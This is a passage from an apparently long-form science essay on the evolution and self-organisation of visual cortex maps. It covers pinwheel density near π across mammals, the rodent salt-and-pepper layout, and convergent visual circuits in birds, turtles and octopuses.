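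The researchers take one picture of the activity for each angle of the stripes and then combine the pictures. Let Eₖ(x) be the activity at point x on the cortex when the stripes have the angle θₖ. Then

z(x) = Σₖ Eₖ(x) e^(2iθₖ)

is a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow. Half the arrow's direction is the angle that point x prefers, and the arrow's length measures how strong the preference is. The factor of 2 is necessary because an edge turned by 180 degrees is the same edge, so 180 degrees of edge angles have to fill the whole circle. At the centre of a pinwheel the arrow has no length, because no angle wins there. On a trip once around the centre, the preferred angle runs through all 180 degrees, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

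The pattern comes in different sizes. Its repeat distance, Λ, is the typical spacing between neighbouring patches that prefer the same angle, usually around a millimetre. Pinwheel density is the number of pinwheels in a square with sides of length Λ. If Λ is 0.8 millimetres, the square covers 0.64 square millimetres, so 6.25 such squares fit in 4 square millimetres of cortex. At a density of 3.14, that area holds about 20 pinwheels. Enlarging a map would lower the number of pinwheels per square millimetre but leave pinwheel density unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare large and small brains.

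### A density close to π

In a 2010 paper in Science, Matthias Kaschube, Fred Wolf and their colleagues compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small primates also called bushbabies). The ferret's ancestors separated from those of the other two more than 65 million years ago, yet pinwheel density was close to π, or 3.14, in all three species.

Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex*, reanalysed the same data. They found an average pinwheel density of 3.14 in 82 ferret maps, 3.08 in 26 tree shrew maps and 3.12 in 9 galago maps. In each species, the average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour was about 0.36 repeat distances, and to the nearest one turning in the same direction about 0.53. Two patterns with the same density could easily differ in these distances, so the agreement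 is unlikely to be a coincidence. Another 21 maps, from ferrets raised in the dark, had an average density of 3.30, slightly but significantly above π, so a ferret can form a nearly normal map without ever having seen anything.

Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012) challenged the Science paper in *Comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"*. They conjectured that pinwheel density depends on body and brain size. If so, the match might reflect only the choice of animals. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"* that their data spanned a 40-fold range of body sizes and did not support the conjecture. In their view, size may limit which circuits can evolve but does not determine the layout. Schottdorf and colleagues later added 13 maps from cats, which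 are many times heavier than tree shrews. The cats' average pinwheel density was 3.24 (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 3.42), which is statistically indistinguishable from π and from the other species' averages.

### A map that organises itself

It is hard to see why natural selection would favour a pinwheel density of 3.14 over, say, 2.5 in animals that live as differently as ferrets and galagos. Kaschube and Wolf propose that the number follows from the way the map grows. Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf had derived it in *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development* (2008), two years before the measurements appeared in *Science*.

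In their model, the neurons in a young V1 have no preferred angles, and small random differences grow into a map. The arrow z at each point changes with time according to the equation

∂z/∂t = [r − (k² + ∇²)²]z + (1 − g)|z|²z − (2 − g) ∫ K(y − x)[|z(y)|²z(x) + ½z(y)²z̄(x)] d²y.

The first term makes patterns grow if their repeat distance is close to 2π/k, and makes others fade. The second describes how a strong preference at a point affects its own further growth. The third is an average over the surrounding cortex, in which K gives nearby points more weight than distant ones. The width of K, σ, sets how far the influence reaches. The number g lies between 0 and 2, so the factor in front of the integral is negative, and strong preferences elsewhere suppress growth at x. When g is below 1, the second term amplifies preferences, and only suppression from a distance limits their growth.

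Kaschube and colleagues assumed certain symmetries and looked for the simplest equation that satisfies them, rather than deriving it from the behaviour of neurons. No place in V1 or direction along its surface is special, so shifting or rotating a map does not change how it develops. No edge angle is special either, so adding the same angle to every preference also makes no difference. If F[z] is the right-hand side of the equation, this means that F[e^(iφ)z] = e^(iφ)F[z] for every φ. A further condition, on how three patterns combine in F, rules out stable maps that leave out some of the angles.

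While the pattern is still weak, the map is a sum of waves with the same repeat distance that run across the cortex in different directions. Each wave suppresses its own growth and that of the others. If suppression reaches only a very short distance, each wave suppresses the others twice as strongly as itself, and only one survives. This produces parallel stripes in which the preferred angle turns steadily, without pinwheels. If suppression reaches further than one repeat distance and g is below 1, each wave suppresses itself more than it suppresses most of the others, and many waves, roughly 2πσ/Λ, survive together. Pinwheels form where these waves cancel out.

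The density then depends on how evenly the directions of the waves are spread:

ρ = π√(1 − 8ξ²/π²).

Here ξ measures unevenness, from 0 for an even spread to 1 when all the waves run towards the same side. The density therefore cannot exceed π in the limit of many waves. As the number of waves grows, a random choice of directions becomes more even, and the density of almost every map approaches π. In simulations with 8 to 15 waves, the average density was already between 2.9 and 3.2. Some fibres in real V1 could carry the suppression, since they run for several millimetres along the cortex and contact both inhibitory and excitatory neurons.

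This is a clear case of a short rule producing an intricate pattern. A cat's V1 covers roughly 300 square millimetres and its map repeats about every 1.1 millimetres, so it contains some 800 pinwheels. The genome does not have to specify the position of any of them. In the model, four numbers (r, k, g and σ) set the statistics of the map, and the position of each pinwheel depends on chance. The four numbers do not fully describe V1, because the equation assumes a sheet of living neurons that can change their connections, as well as signals from the eye that make a preference for angles possible.

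Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the cortex can organise itself. University of Minnesota Medical School's *U of M research team demonstrates cortex's self-organizing abilities in neural development* (2024) describes an experiment in which young cortex turned unorganised input into highly organised patterns of activity, apparently without help from other parts of the brain. Bernstein Network's *Like ripples in the sand* (2024), from the German side of the same collaboration, compares the patterns to ripples in sand. Many equations produce ripples, however, so the experiment does not single out this one.

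Measurements of the maps rule out several alternatives. One is that V1 neurons receive random connections from nearby cells in the retina, so the retina's layout determines the map. Schottdorf and colleagues calculated that a perfectly regular retina would give a pinwheel density of 3.46, and that adding realistic irregularities does not make the model fit the data. In another model, the elastic net, the map is a compromise between representing every angle at every place in the visual scene and keeping similar neurons together. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, found that the versions researchers had studied produce stripes or a regular grid of pinwheels. The model matched real maps only under extreme settings, where strong long-range suppression again produced the match.

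But mechanisms other than long-range suppression can also produce a density near π. *The influence of astrocytes on the width of orientation hypercolumns* describes a simulation in which the layout depends on the reach of astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons. When their reach was large enough for a clear map to form, the density settled around π. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps* suggests that the layout might instead come from interactions between the orientation map and other maps in V1. The measurements therefore favour some process of self-organisation, but they don't show which one the brain uses.

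### Separate origins or a shared inheritance

Schottdorf and colleagues think ferrets and galagos most likely evolved their maps separately rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. One reason is that their last common ancestor was a small, shrew-like animal that probably had no orientation columns. Keil and Wolf report that the whole neocortex of a related fossil mammal was about 4 millimetres long, and that the tenrec, a living animal thought to resemble the ancestor, has a visual cortex of about 2 square millimetres. One repeat of the pattern takes up between 0.4 and 1.4 square millimetres, so a visual cortex the size of the tenrec's would have room for between one and five repeats. No living mammal with a visual cortex that small is known to have orientation columns.

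The other reason is that different species produce the preference for angles with different circuits. It already appears in layer 4 in cats, but only above layer 4 in tree shrews. This is weaker evidence, because lineages can inherit a trait and later change how they produce it.

Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, then looked for pinwheels in tammar wallabies, small kangaroos whose ancestors separated from those of cats and people about 160 million years ago. They found pinwheels in all six animals they imaged. About three quarters of the 195 neurons they recorded from preferred a particular angle, much as in cats.

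Jung and colleagues suggest that the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals may already have had the genes needed to form pinwheels. Their view requires fewer changes on the family tree. If the ancestor had pinwheels, a single loss, in the branch that led to rodents and rabbits, explains all the animals studied so far. If it did not, pinwheels must have appeared at least three times: in marsupials, in the branch that includes cats and ferrets, and in the branch that includes primates and tree shrews. But counting changes this way assumes that pinwheels are about as hard to gain as to lose, and those who believe in convergence dispute this because they hold that pinwheels are easy to gain.

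The wallaby's maps also differ from the others, even though they contain pinwheels. Pinwheel density averaged 2.62 and ranged from 1.95 to 2.97 across the six animals. These values give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.2 to 3.0, which excludes π. In the part of V1 that handles peripheral vision, the preferred angles lay in long bands with pinwheels along their borders. Between two thirds and three quarters of the imaged area responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal edges, which conflicts with the model's assumption that no angle is special. Six animals are too few to settle the density for the species, and Jung and colleagues imaged different parts of V1 in different animals. Still, the precise agreement found in the original comparison does not clearly extend to marsupials.

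A third possibility fits both the fossils and the wallaby. The ancestor may have had the cell types and growth rules that produce a map but too little cortex for one to form. Several lineages could then have developed pinwheels separately as their brains grew. Jung and colleagues propose something similar, that all mammals probably carry the necessary genes but the map appears only in animals with a certain kind of eyesight. The maps would then be only partly convergent, since each lineage would have repeated little more than an increase in size or a change in the eye.

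### The scattered layout of rodents and rabbits

Mice, rats, squirrels and rabbits also have V1 neurons that prefer edges at particular angles, but neurons with different preferences lie side by side in no obvious order, which researchers call a salt-and-pepper layout. The neurons still form an orderly map of the visual scene. In mice, neurons in narrow vertical threads about 30 micrometres wide tend to have similar preferences, but these threads do not form a larger pattern.

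The grey squirrel is active by day and has sharp vision, and its V1 otherwise looks much like a ferret's, yet it has no pinwheels, so poor eyesight cannot explain the scattered layout. According to Ibbotson and Jung, an animal's way of life does not explain the difference either. Most primates eat fruit and have pinwheels, but a rodent that hunts has the scattered layout. Cats have pinwheels even though they are largely nocturnal, and squirrels lack them despite being active by day.

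Weigand, Sartori and Cuntz (2017), in *Universal transition from unstructured to structured neural maps*, proposed that the number of neurons determines whether they form a pinwheel or a salt-and-pepper pattern. They assumed only that neurons with similar preferences connect more strongly, and that the brain saves wiring by keeping connected neurons close together. Their program starts with only a list of connections, compares those of every pair of neurons, and places neurons with similar connections near one another on a flat surface. Under the same connection rule, many neurons form a pinwheel and few form a salt-and-pepper pattern. This is probably because the connections are partly random, and each neuron in a small network has so few of them that chance hides the effect of shared preferences.

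Max Planck Society's *Cell number determines structure of neural maps* reports that a second model, adapted from the physics of magnetism, showed the same switch. The researchers inferred that the capybara, the largest rodent, might have pinwheels. The idea also fits the finding in the MICrONS data that in mice, too, neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Mice and cats could then have much the same wiring rule and differ mainly in how many neurons follow it.

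Weigand and Cuntz (2020), in *A simple model for detailed visual cortex maps predicts fixed hypercolumn sizes*, quantified the proposal. They found about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel across species, and their model produces a scattered layout when V1 has room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels. This implies a threshold of around nine million neurons. The table compares some species near that threshold, using figures from Ibbotson and Jung, Jung and colleagues, and Schmidt and Wolf (2021), in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?*. The last column gives the density of output cells in the most crowded part of the retina divided by their density towards its edge.

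| Species | Layout | V1 area (mm²) | V1 neurons (millions) | Retinal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | scattered | 80 | 6 | below 4 |
| Agouti | scattered | 320 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Ferret | pinwheels | – | 7.6 | above 7 |
| Tree shrew | pinwheels | 60 | 8 | above 7 |
| Mouse lemur | pinwheels | 48 | – | 22 |

The ferret and the tree shrew have pinwheels despite falling slightly below the threshold, but the figures are rough enough to allow for that. The agouti, a large South American rodent, is harder to reconcile with a threshold. It has about 50 percent more V1 neurons than a tree shrew, yet imaging found no map. The mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, has less than a sixth of the agouti's V1 area and has normal pinwheels. Schmidt and Wolf conclude that neither the size of V1 nor its number of neurons determines the layout. The number of neurons may still matter, as it does in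 the models, but it cannot explain why some of these species have pinwheels and others don't.

The retinal ratio sorts them correctly. Every species studied with a ratio below 4 has the scattered layout, and every one with a ratio above 7 has pinwheels, including the wallaby, whose ratio is 20. Jung and colleagues suggest that a crowded central retina sends signals to a disproportionately large number of V1 neurons, which encourages those with similar preferences to cluster. However, Schmidt and Wolf point out that the ratio is linked to ancestry. All the species with low ratios are rodents or rabbits, which form a single branch of the family tree, so their scattered layout may go back to one event in a common ancestor. If so, adding more rodents to the table would hardly help to identify the cause. A better test would be a low-ratio animal from another branch, or a high-ratio rodent.

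### Whether sight needs the map

The agouti's V1 neurons have small receptive fields and are only slightly less selective for edge angles than a cat's. An animal can therefore detect edges well and see sharply without pinwheels. Wilson and Bednar's *What, if anything, are topological maps for?* questions whether such maps have any purpose. They might save wiring or be a side effect of how the cortex grows.

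One finding hints at a practical difference. Schmidt and Wolf report that when experimenters make the stripes twice as fine, the angle a rodent's neuron prefers can shift by about 30 degrees, while a cat's neurons keep their preferences. In a model, the shift occurs because rodent neurons receive a random mixture of inputs that prefer different angles. A cat's neurons may therefore give more reliable information about angles, but nobody has shown that the map itself is responsible or that rodents see less well as a result.

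An orientation map records where neurons lie, but what a network computes depends on how they connect. If someone moved every neuron in a cat's V1 to a random place and kept all the connections, the pinwheels would disappear. The wires would be longer and the signals slower, but the network would perform the same computation. Computation can also differ between species with almost identical maps, as in cats and tree shrews, which extract the angle of an edge at different stages. A short rule for the layout is therefore no evidence that the computation has a short description.

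If a pinwheel density of π follows from growth and long-range suppression, then finding it in different mammals gives us little evidence about how hard it was to evolve a circuit that can see, even if orientation maps did arise several times. Sand forms similar ripples on beaches all over the world, but that doesn't show that the ripples solve a shared problem. Animals that see well with brains built on a different plan are a better test of the argument from convergence, because growth rules for a mammalian cortex cannot explain what those animals have in common with us.

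## Comparing vision and cognition in birds, turtles and octopuses

Crows, ravens and parrots have brains of roughly 10 to 20 grams and no six-layered cortex, yet they match apes on some tests of reasoning. Their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago. Either birds and mammals inherited the circuits behind these abilities from their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal, or such circuits evolved at least twice.

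### What birds can do

The broadest comparison uses the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, some about physical objects and some about other individuals. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers first gave it to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children beat the apes on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that young ravens, tested on an adapted version, did about as well as adult apes at judging quantities, understanding cause and effect, learning from others, communicating, and working out what others know. The ravens' skills were fully developed at four months.

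The ravens struggled with some other parts of the test battery. Apes and toddlers also score similarly on the physical tasks, so a raven that matches a chimpanzee on them may still differ from it greatly.

Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, measured working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. They trained two carrion crows on a task adapted from an experiment with rhesus monkeys. The crows could hold about four items, much like the monkeys. In both species, memory for the left and right halves of the visual scene had largely separate limits, so adding items on one side did little to impair memory for the other.

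*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews experiments in which crows had to report whether they had seen a stimulus. Some stimuli were so faint that the crows detected them only about half the time. The experimenters recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region that performs many of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Some neurons there fired when a crow reported a stimulus, whether or not one had appeared, and stayed silent when it reported none. A second group signalled that nothing had appeared, which the crows had also learned to report.

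Birds can have such abilities in a small brain partly because their neurons are tightly packed. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the region from which the cortex develops in mammals. That is about as many as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex, but several times fewer than a chimpanzee has.

### Karten, Puelles and the origin of the bird circuit

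In the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists saw only unlayered clusters of neurons in the bird forebrain and assumed that most bird behaviour was reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at MIT, changed this view in the 1960s by tracing connections in pigeons. Much of a bird's pallium is a large mass of neuron clusters called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Karten found that the DVR's circuits resemble those of the neocortex.

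The basic circuit has three stages. In the visual part of the DVR, neurons in the entopallium receive signals from the thalamus, as layer 4 does in the cortex. They pass the signals to the dorsal nidopallium, which combines them with other signals, as layers 2 and 3 do. The arcopallium then sends the result out of the pallium, as the deep layers do. In 1969 Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. If so, its cells came to be arranged in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds.

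Some genetic evidence supports Karten. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, report that neurons in the chicken pallium express counterparts of genes that mark particular layers of the neocortex in mammals.

Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, studied embryos instead and reached the opposite conclusion. The neocortex grows from the upper, or dorsal, part of the embryonic pallium. The DVR grows from lower parts, which in mammals produce much of the amygdala and the cortex for smell. Puelles argued that structures from different parts of the embryo must have evolved separately, however similar their circuits. He identified the bird's counterpart of the neocortex as the hyperpallium, a region at the top of the brain. The hyperpallium also receives visual signals and has a three-station circuit.

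Comparisons of adult cells have supported different conclusions about the ancestry of DVR neurons, depending on which genes researchers include. *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes* (Zaremba, 2025) describes earlier work on reptiles in which DVR neurons looked like neocortical neurons when researchers compared all the active genes. When they compared only the genes for transcription factors, which control other genes, the DVR neurons looked more like cells of the amygdala and smell cortex. Many researchers consider transcription factors the better guide to ancestry, because unrelated cells that do the same work may evolve to use the same genes for it.

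### The three studies of February 2025

Three groups published new evidence in *Science* in February 2025. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025), Fernando García-Moreno's group in Spain asked whether sensory circuits develop in the same way in different animals. The researchers injected chick and gecko embryos at three stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons formed just after an injection keep the label, so the researchers could later see where the neurons from each stage had settled. They compared the results with the known order in which neurons form in mice.

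In the mouse cortex, the output neurons of the deep layers form first, followed by the input neurons of layer 4 and then the neurons of layers 2 and 3. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first. The chick's hyperpallium follows neither order. Most of its neurons form in the middle and late stages, and neurons from the same stage end up at all three stations. In geckos, output neurons form first in the dorsal cortex, as in mice, while input neurons form first in the DVR, as in chicks. The gecko results come from only eight embryos.

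The researchers also compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. They pooled equal numbers of cells from the two species and used a program to group them by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons did.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately, though they accept that their method cannot rule out inheritance. Their argument assumes that an inherited circuit would keep developing in the same way. The cerebellum does, as its circuit forms in the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals. But lineages can also keep a structure while its development changes, as with orientation maps. The researchers add that nobody has described the three-station circuit in amphibians or confirmed it in fish. This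 is weak evidence against Karten's view, because the circuit could have arisen in the common ancestor of birds and mammals after its lineage split from that of amphibians.

The group also simulated the growth of the chick and mouse circuits as randomly connected networks, adding neurons in the order and at the rates that each species follows. The two networks developed similar spontaneous activity. The researchers take this as a sign that similar demands shaped both circuits. This evidence is weak, because randomly connected networks do not process images, and similar spontaneous activity could accompany very different computations.

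*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an atlas of cell types in the whole chicken pallium, in adults and during development, and compares it with atlases from mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory, are also similar across species, but most of those elsewhere in the pallium have diverged. The main exception is the mesopallium, a bird region whose neurons resemble those of the deep cortical layers and of the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. Some neurons of the nidopallium, another bird region, resemble cells in the mammalian smell cortex.

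The atlas also showed that neurons in birds' hyperpallium and nidopallium, which start out in different parts of the embryo, become much more alike in their gene activity late in development. Cells of different origin can therefore become similar within a single brain. This weakens any argument that adult cells share an origin because they are alike, including the one Karten's supporters make. The finding also conflicts with an idea some of Puelles's supporters rely on, that a neuron's starting place in the embryo fixes what it becomes.

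*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compares enhancers in humans, mice and chickens. Enhancers are short stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells when the right combination of transcription factors binds to them. The group trained deep-learning models to recognise the combinations characteristic of each cell type. This method can detect a shared control code even where the DNA sequence has changed, as VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025) explains. The codes for inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells were very similar across species. Those for excitatory neurons varied, and the closest match was again between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the cortex.

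Using different methods, the three groups all found that birds and mammals inherited most of their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor, while most of their excitatory neurons diverged. Researchers still disagree about whether this supports Karten or Puelles. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, sides with Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks the results fit Karten better. García-Moreno thinks both were right, Karten about the similar circuits and Puelles about their different development. But the case for Karten's inference that similar circuits must come from a common ancestor is now much weaker.

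These arguments also depend on a map of the pallium that is still unsettled. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, describe rival schemes with four and six embryonic divisions, and another in which the bird pallium has no such sharp divisions. Their comparison of turtles and geckos suggests that the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals already had a DVR and several areas of simple cortex. If so, birds and mammals enlarged different parts of the same inherited pallium.

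### Two visual pathways in birds

Birds and mammals have similar retinas because they inherited them from a common ancestor. *Conservation of cis-regulatory codes over half a billion years* (Morshedian, Fain and colleagues, 2025) compared retinas from lampreys, fish, birds and mammals. The six main classes of retinal cell have persisted since the first vertebrates, along with much of the code that controls their genes. Some similarities in how birds and mammals process images may therefore begin in the eye.

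Signals from a bird's retina reach the pallium by two routes, which Rusciano and Bagnoli (2025) compare with those of mammals in *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway*. The thalamofugal pathway runs through the thalamus to the visual part of the hyperpallium, or Wulst, and corresponds to the mammalian route through the thalamus to V1. The tectofugal pathway runs to the optic tectum in the midbrain, then to the nucleus rotundus in the thalamus, and then to the entopallium. Its mammalian counterpart runs from the superior colliculus through another part of the thalamus to visual areas beyond V1. Most birds depend mainly on the tectofugal pathway, whereas most mammals depend mainly on the route to V1.

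Both routes may be very old. Rusciano and Bagnoli mention that lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours before vertebrates had jaws, have thalamic neurons that relay signals from the retina to the pallium. Birds and mammals probably inherited a way of sending visual signals to the pallium and then evolved different ways of processing them there.

The barn owl's visual system has the best-known similarity to that of mammals. In 1976 Jack Pettigrew and Masakazu Konishi found neurons in the owl's Wulst that, like those in a cat's V1, respond to edges at a particular angle and to differences between the two eyes' views that indicate depth. Pettigrew and Guang Bin Liu later used optical imaging to show that the Wulst also contains a mosaic of patches that respond most strongly to different angles. Owls, cats and monkeys all have forward-facing eyes with overlapping views, so the same task may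 have favoured similar cells. However, the Wulst and V1 both develop from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium, so the similarities are less independent than they appear.

In 2020 a team that included Güntürkün found that some of the bird pallium is more like cortex than anatomists had thought. The researchers used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in thin slices of brain, and traced the connections of individual neurons. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe fibres in the sensory areas that run at right angles to each other, forming layers and columns with a circuit that repeats across the tissue. The NCL has no such pattern, though it is involved when a crow reports what it has seen. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers suit the senses because signals from the retina arrive as a flat map, and a stack of flat sheets can analyse every point for several features.

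If this is right, layers help an animal to see but are unnecessary for the more flexible kinds of thought, and birds, unlike mammals, use visibly different tissue for the two. Both kinds of tissue could still share a learning rule.

Neurons in the entopallium respond to simple features such as colour, brightness and the angle of edges. They send signals to the ventrolateral mesopallium (MVL), which helps a pigeon recognise objects despite changes in appearance and sort them into categories. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected pigeons with a virus that spreads from each neuron to the neurons that receive its signals. Injections into the entopallium labelled many cells in the MVL, but injections into the MVL labelled only a few in the entopallium. Some MVL neurons both received signals from the entopallium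 and sent signals back.

This arrangement resembles the mammalian visual cortex. But the receptive fields in the two pigeon areas were almost the same size on average, whereas in primates they grow larger from one visual area to the next. The MVL fields were longer and narrower, with an average length-to-width ratio of 2.31, compared with 1.90 in the entopallium. Lu and colleagues recorded from only 16 neurons in the entopallium and 24 in the MVL, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in size. If the similarity in size holds up, pigeons recognise objects without the steady widening of receptive fields that many models of mammalian vision rely on.

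However, many of the MVL neurons in this circuit express the gene *SATB2*, and they belong to the mesopallium, the part of the bird pallium whose excitatory neurons most resemble mammalian ones. The later stage of the pigeon's visual system may therefore contain more inherited cell types than the earlier one.

### What a turtle's cortex responds to

Turtles have a simple, three-layered visual cortex called the dorsal cortex. Many researchers regard it as the reptilian counterpart of the neocortex and as a rough guide to the cortex of the common ancestor of reptiles and mammals. Earlier recordings from anaesthetised turtles showed no clear receptive fields and no preference for edges at particular angles. *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex* (Becker, Leberstein and Shein-Idelson, 2025) reports recordings from turtles that were awake and free to move their heads.

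The turtles faced a screen on which a white triangle appeared in the same place in most trials and somewhere else in about one in ten. Their cortex responded more strongly when the triangle appeared in the unexpected place. This difference held on average across 50 sessions with 11 turtles, and it was clear in 28 of those sessions when analysed individually. It also held when the researchers replaced the triangle with a picture of a turtle's head emerging from a pond.

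When a turtle turns its head, it sees the same triangle with a different part of its retina. New viewing angles did not bring the strong response back, as they should have if the cortex had only become less responsive to signals from one part of the retina. The extra response to an unexpected place was about the same whether the turtle was looking left or right, and recordings from a head-mounted camera on three turtles showed that their eyes were not cancelling out the head movements. Turning the head produced a weaker response than a single triangle did, even though it changes the image on the whole retina. The cortex therefore seems to register where things are in the outside world.

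In textbook models of mammalian vision, this kind of stability emerges in steps, from V1 through the higher visual areas. The turtle has almost no such series of areas. Becker and colleagues suggest that the ancestral cortex could already detect changes in the outside world, and that mammals evolved V1's small edge detectors later.

If the common ancestor of birds and mammals had a cortex that could already perform a difficult visual task, the case for convergence would be weaker for that ability, because the two groups would not have had to evolve it separately. But if the ancestor's cortex had no edge detectors, owls and cats must have evolved theirs independently, which would strengthen the case.

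Both conclusions depend on how well a living turtle represents an animal that lived 320 million years ago, and turtles have been evolving since then for as long as we have. The dorsal cortex also receives signals from the DVR, where some of the computation may take place. The researchers mainly recorded field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many cells, so they could not tell what individual neurons were computing. The result also concerns where something appears, and an animal could have this ability without being able to recognise an object from a new angle.

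### Octopus eyes and brains

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system and, at most, simple light-sensitive organs. Octopuses have since evolved large brains separately from vertebrates. According to Quanta Magazine, they solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids, escape from aquarium tanks and carry shells to use as shields. However, researchers have much less systematic evidence about reasoning in octopuses than in ravens or apes.

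An octopus's eye works like a camera, as ours does, with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but differences in the details suggest that the two eyes evolved separately. Our retina grows out of the brain, whereas the octopus's grows from the skin of the embryo. Our light-sensitive cells face away from the light, and their signals leave through a hole in the retina that causes a blind spot, which the octopus lacks because its cells face the light. Our retina also contains several kinds of neuron that process the image before it leaves the eye, but an octopus's light-sensitive cells send their signals straight to the brain.

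An octopus has about 500 million neurons. Around two thirds are in its arms, and most of the rest are in two large optic lobes, one behind each eye. The brain itself surrounds the gullet and has no pallium, thalamus or cortex.

In 2023 Judit Pungor, Cristopher Niell and their colleagues published the first direct recordings of how neurons in an octopus's brain respond to images. They filled the optic lobe with a dye that glows more brightly when a neuron is active and showed the eye small light and dark spots. Neurons responded to spots in particular parts of the visual scene, called their receptive fields, and these fields formed an orderly map of the scene. Some neurons responded to light spots and others to dark ones. Deeper in the lobe, more neurons responded to dark spots, and neurons responded to a narrower range of spot sizes. The octopus also processed light and dark spots differently,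 which the researchers suggest may suit vision under water.

Vertebrate visual systems also have maps of the scene and separate responses to light and dark, mostly beginning in the retina. These early steps explain little about how an octopus recognises a crab. In the 1950s the psychologist Stuart Sutherland trained octopuses to tell upright rectangles from horizontal ones, but they did badly with two rectangles that slanted in opposite directions. Young children and many other animals also find mirror-image slants hard. Octopuses must therefore extract some information about angles, but nobody has shown that they do it with cells like those in V1.

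### Old parts in new organs

Octopus eyes and ours evolved largely independently, but both detect light with opsins, as do the eyes of all other animals. Opsins are proteins that change shape when light strikes them. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had at least two kinds. Octopuses use one kind in their eyes, and our rods and cones use another. We still have a relative of the octopus kind, melanopsin, in a few retinal cells that help set the body's daily rhythm.

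A gene called *PAX6* helps to start eye development in vertebrates, insects and squid. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Switzerland switched on the mouse version of the gene in parts of fruit fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and the flies grew extra eyes there. Another group later got the same result with the squid version. The extra eyes were the compound eyes of a fly, so the mouse gene had triggered the fly's own eye-building process. *PAX6* also helps to form the nose and parts of the brain, and even roundworms, which have no eyes, carry a version of it.

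Biologists use the term deep homology for cases like this, in which organs evolve separately in different lineages but use genes and other parts inherited from a common ancestor. A lens needs a clear, dense material, which evolved from different proteins in octopuses and humans. The main proteins in octopus lenses evolved from enzymes that remove toxins, while one of the main proteins in human lenses evolved from a family that protects cells from heat and other stress.

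Brains also have inherited parts, since the common ancestor already had neurons, synapses and many of the molecules that carry signals between cells. But some genetic similarities arose later. An octopus genome sequenced in 2015 has 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that in mammals help neurons distinguish their own branches from those of other cells. Mammals have fewer than half as many of these genes, and most other invertebrates have only a few. The gene family therefore expanded separately in octopuses and vertebrates, perhaps because large nervous systems need many different protocadherins to tell cells apart.

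### How independent the cases are

Birds and mammals give the best evidence of convergence in complex thought, but they are the less independent pair. Their common ancestor already had the retina, the routes to the pallium, most kinds of inhibitory neuron and probably a cortex that received visual signals. The two lineages seem to have separately evolved a large pallium with new excitatory cell types in similar three-station circuits. That is a substantial change to evolve twice, but both lineages started with a brain that had already been evolving for some 200 million years since the first vertebrates.

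Octopuses inherited far less in common with us than birds and turtles did. They share with us many genes, the basic workings of neurons and the need to see, but no brain region that anatomists can match to one of ours. They therefore resemble vertebrates most in the task of seeing and the optics of the eye, and to some extent in a few early steps of image processing. Nobody knows enough about the circuits that handle later steps to say whether those circuits converged on ours.

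In both comparisons, the tasks are more similar than the cells that perform them. Birds evolved circuits like ours with different excitatory neurons, so the abilities that crows and apes share do not require a particular set of cortical cells. But birds and mammals both inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor, so comparing the two cannot show how hard those neurons were to evolve.

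## Simple rules that reproduce the cells of the visual cortex

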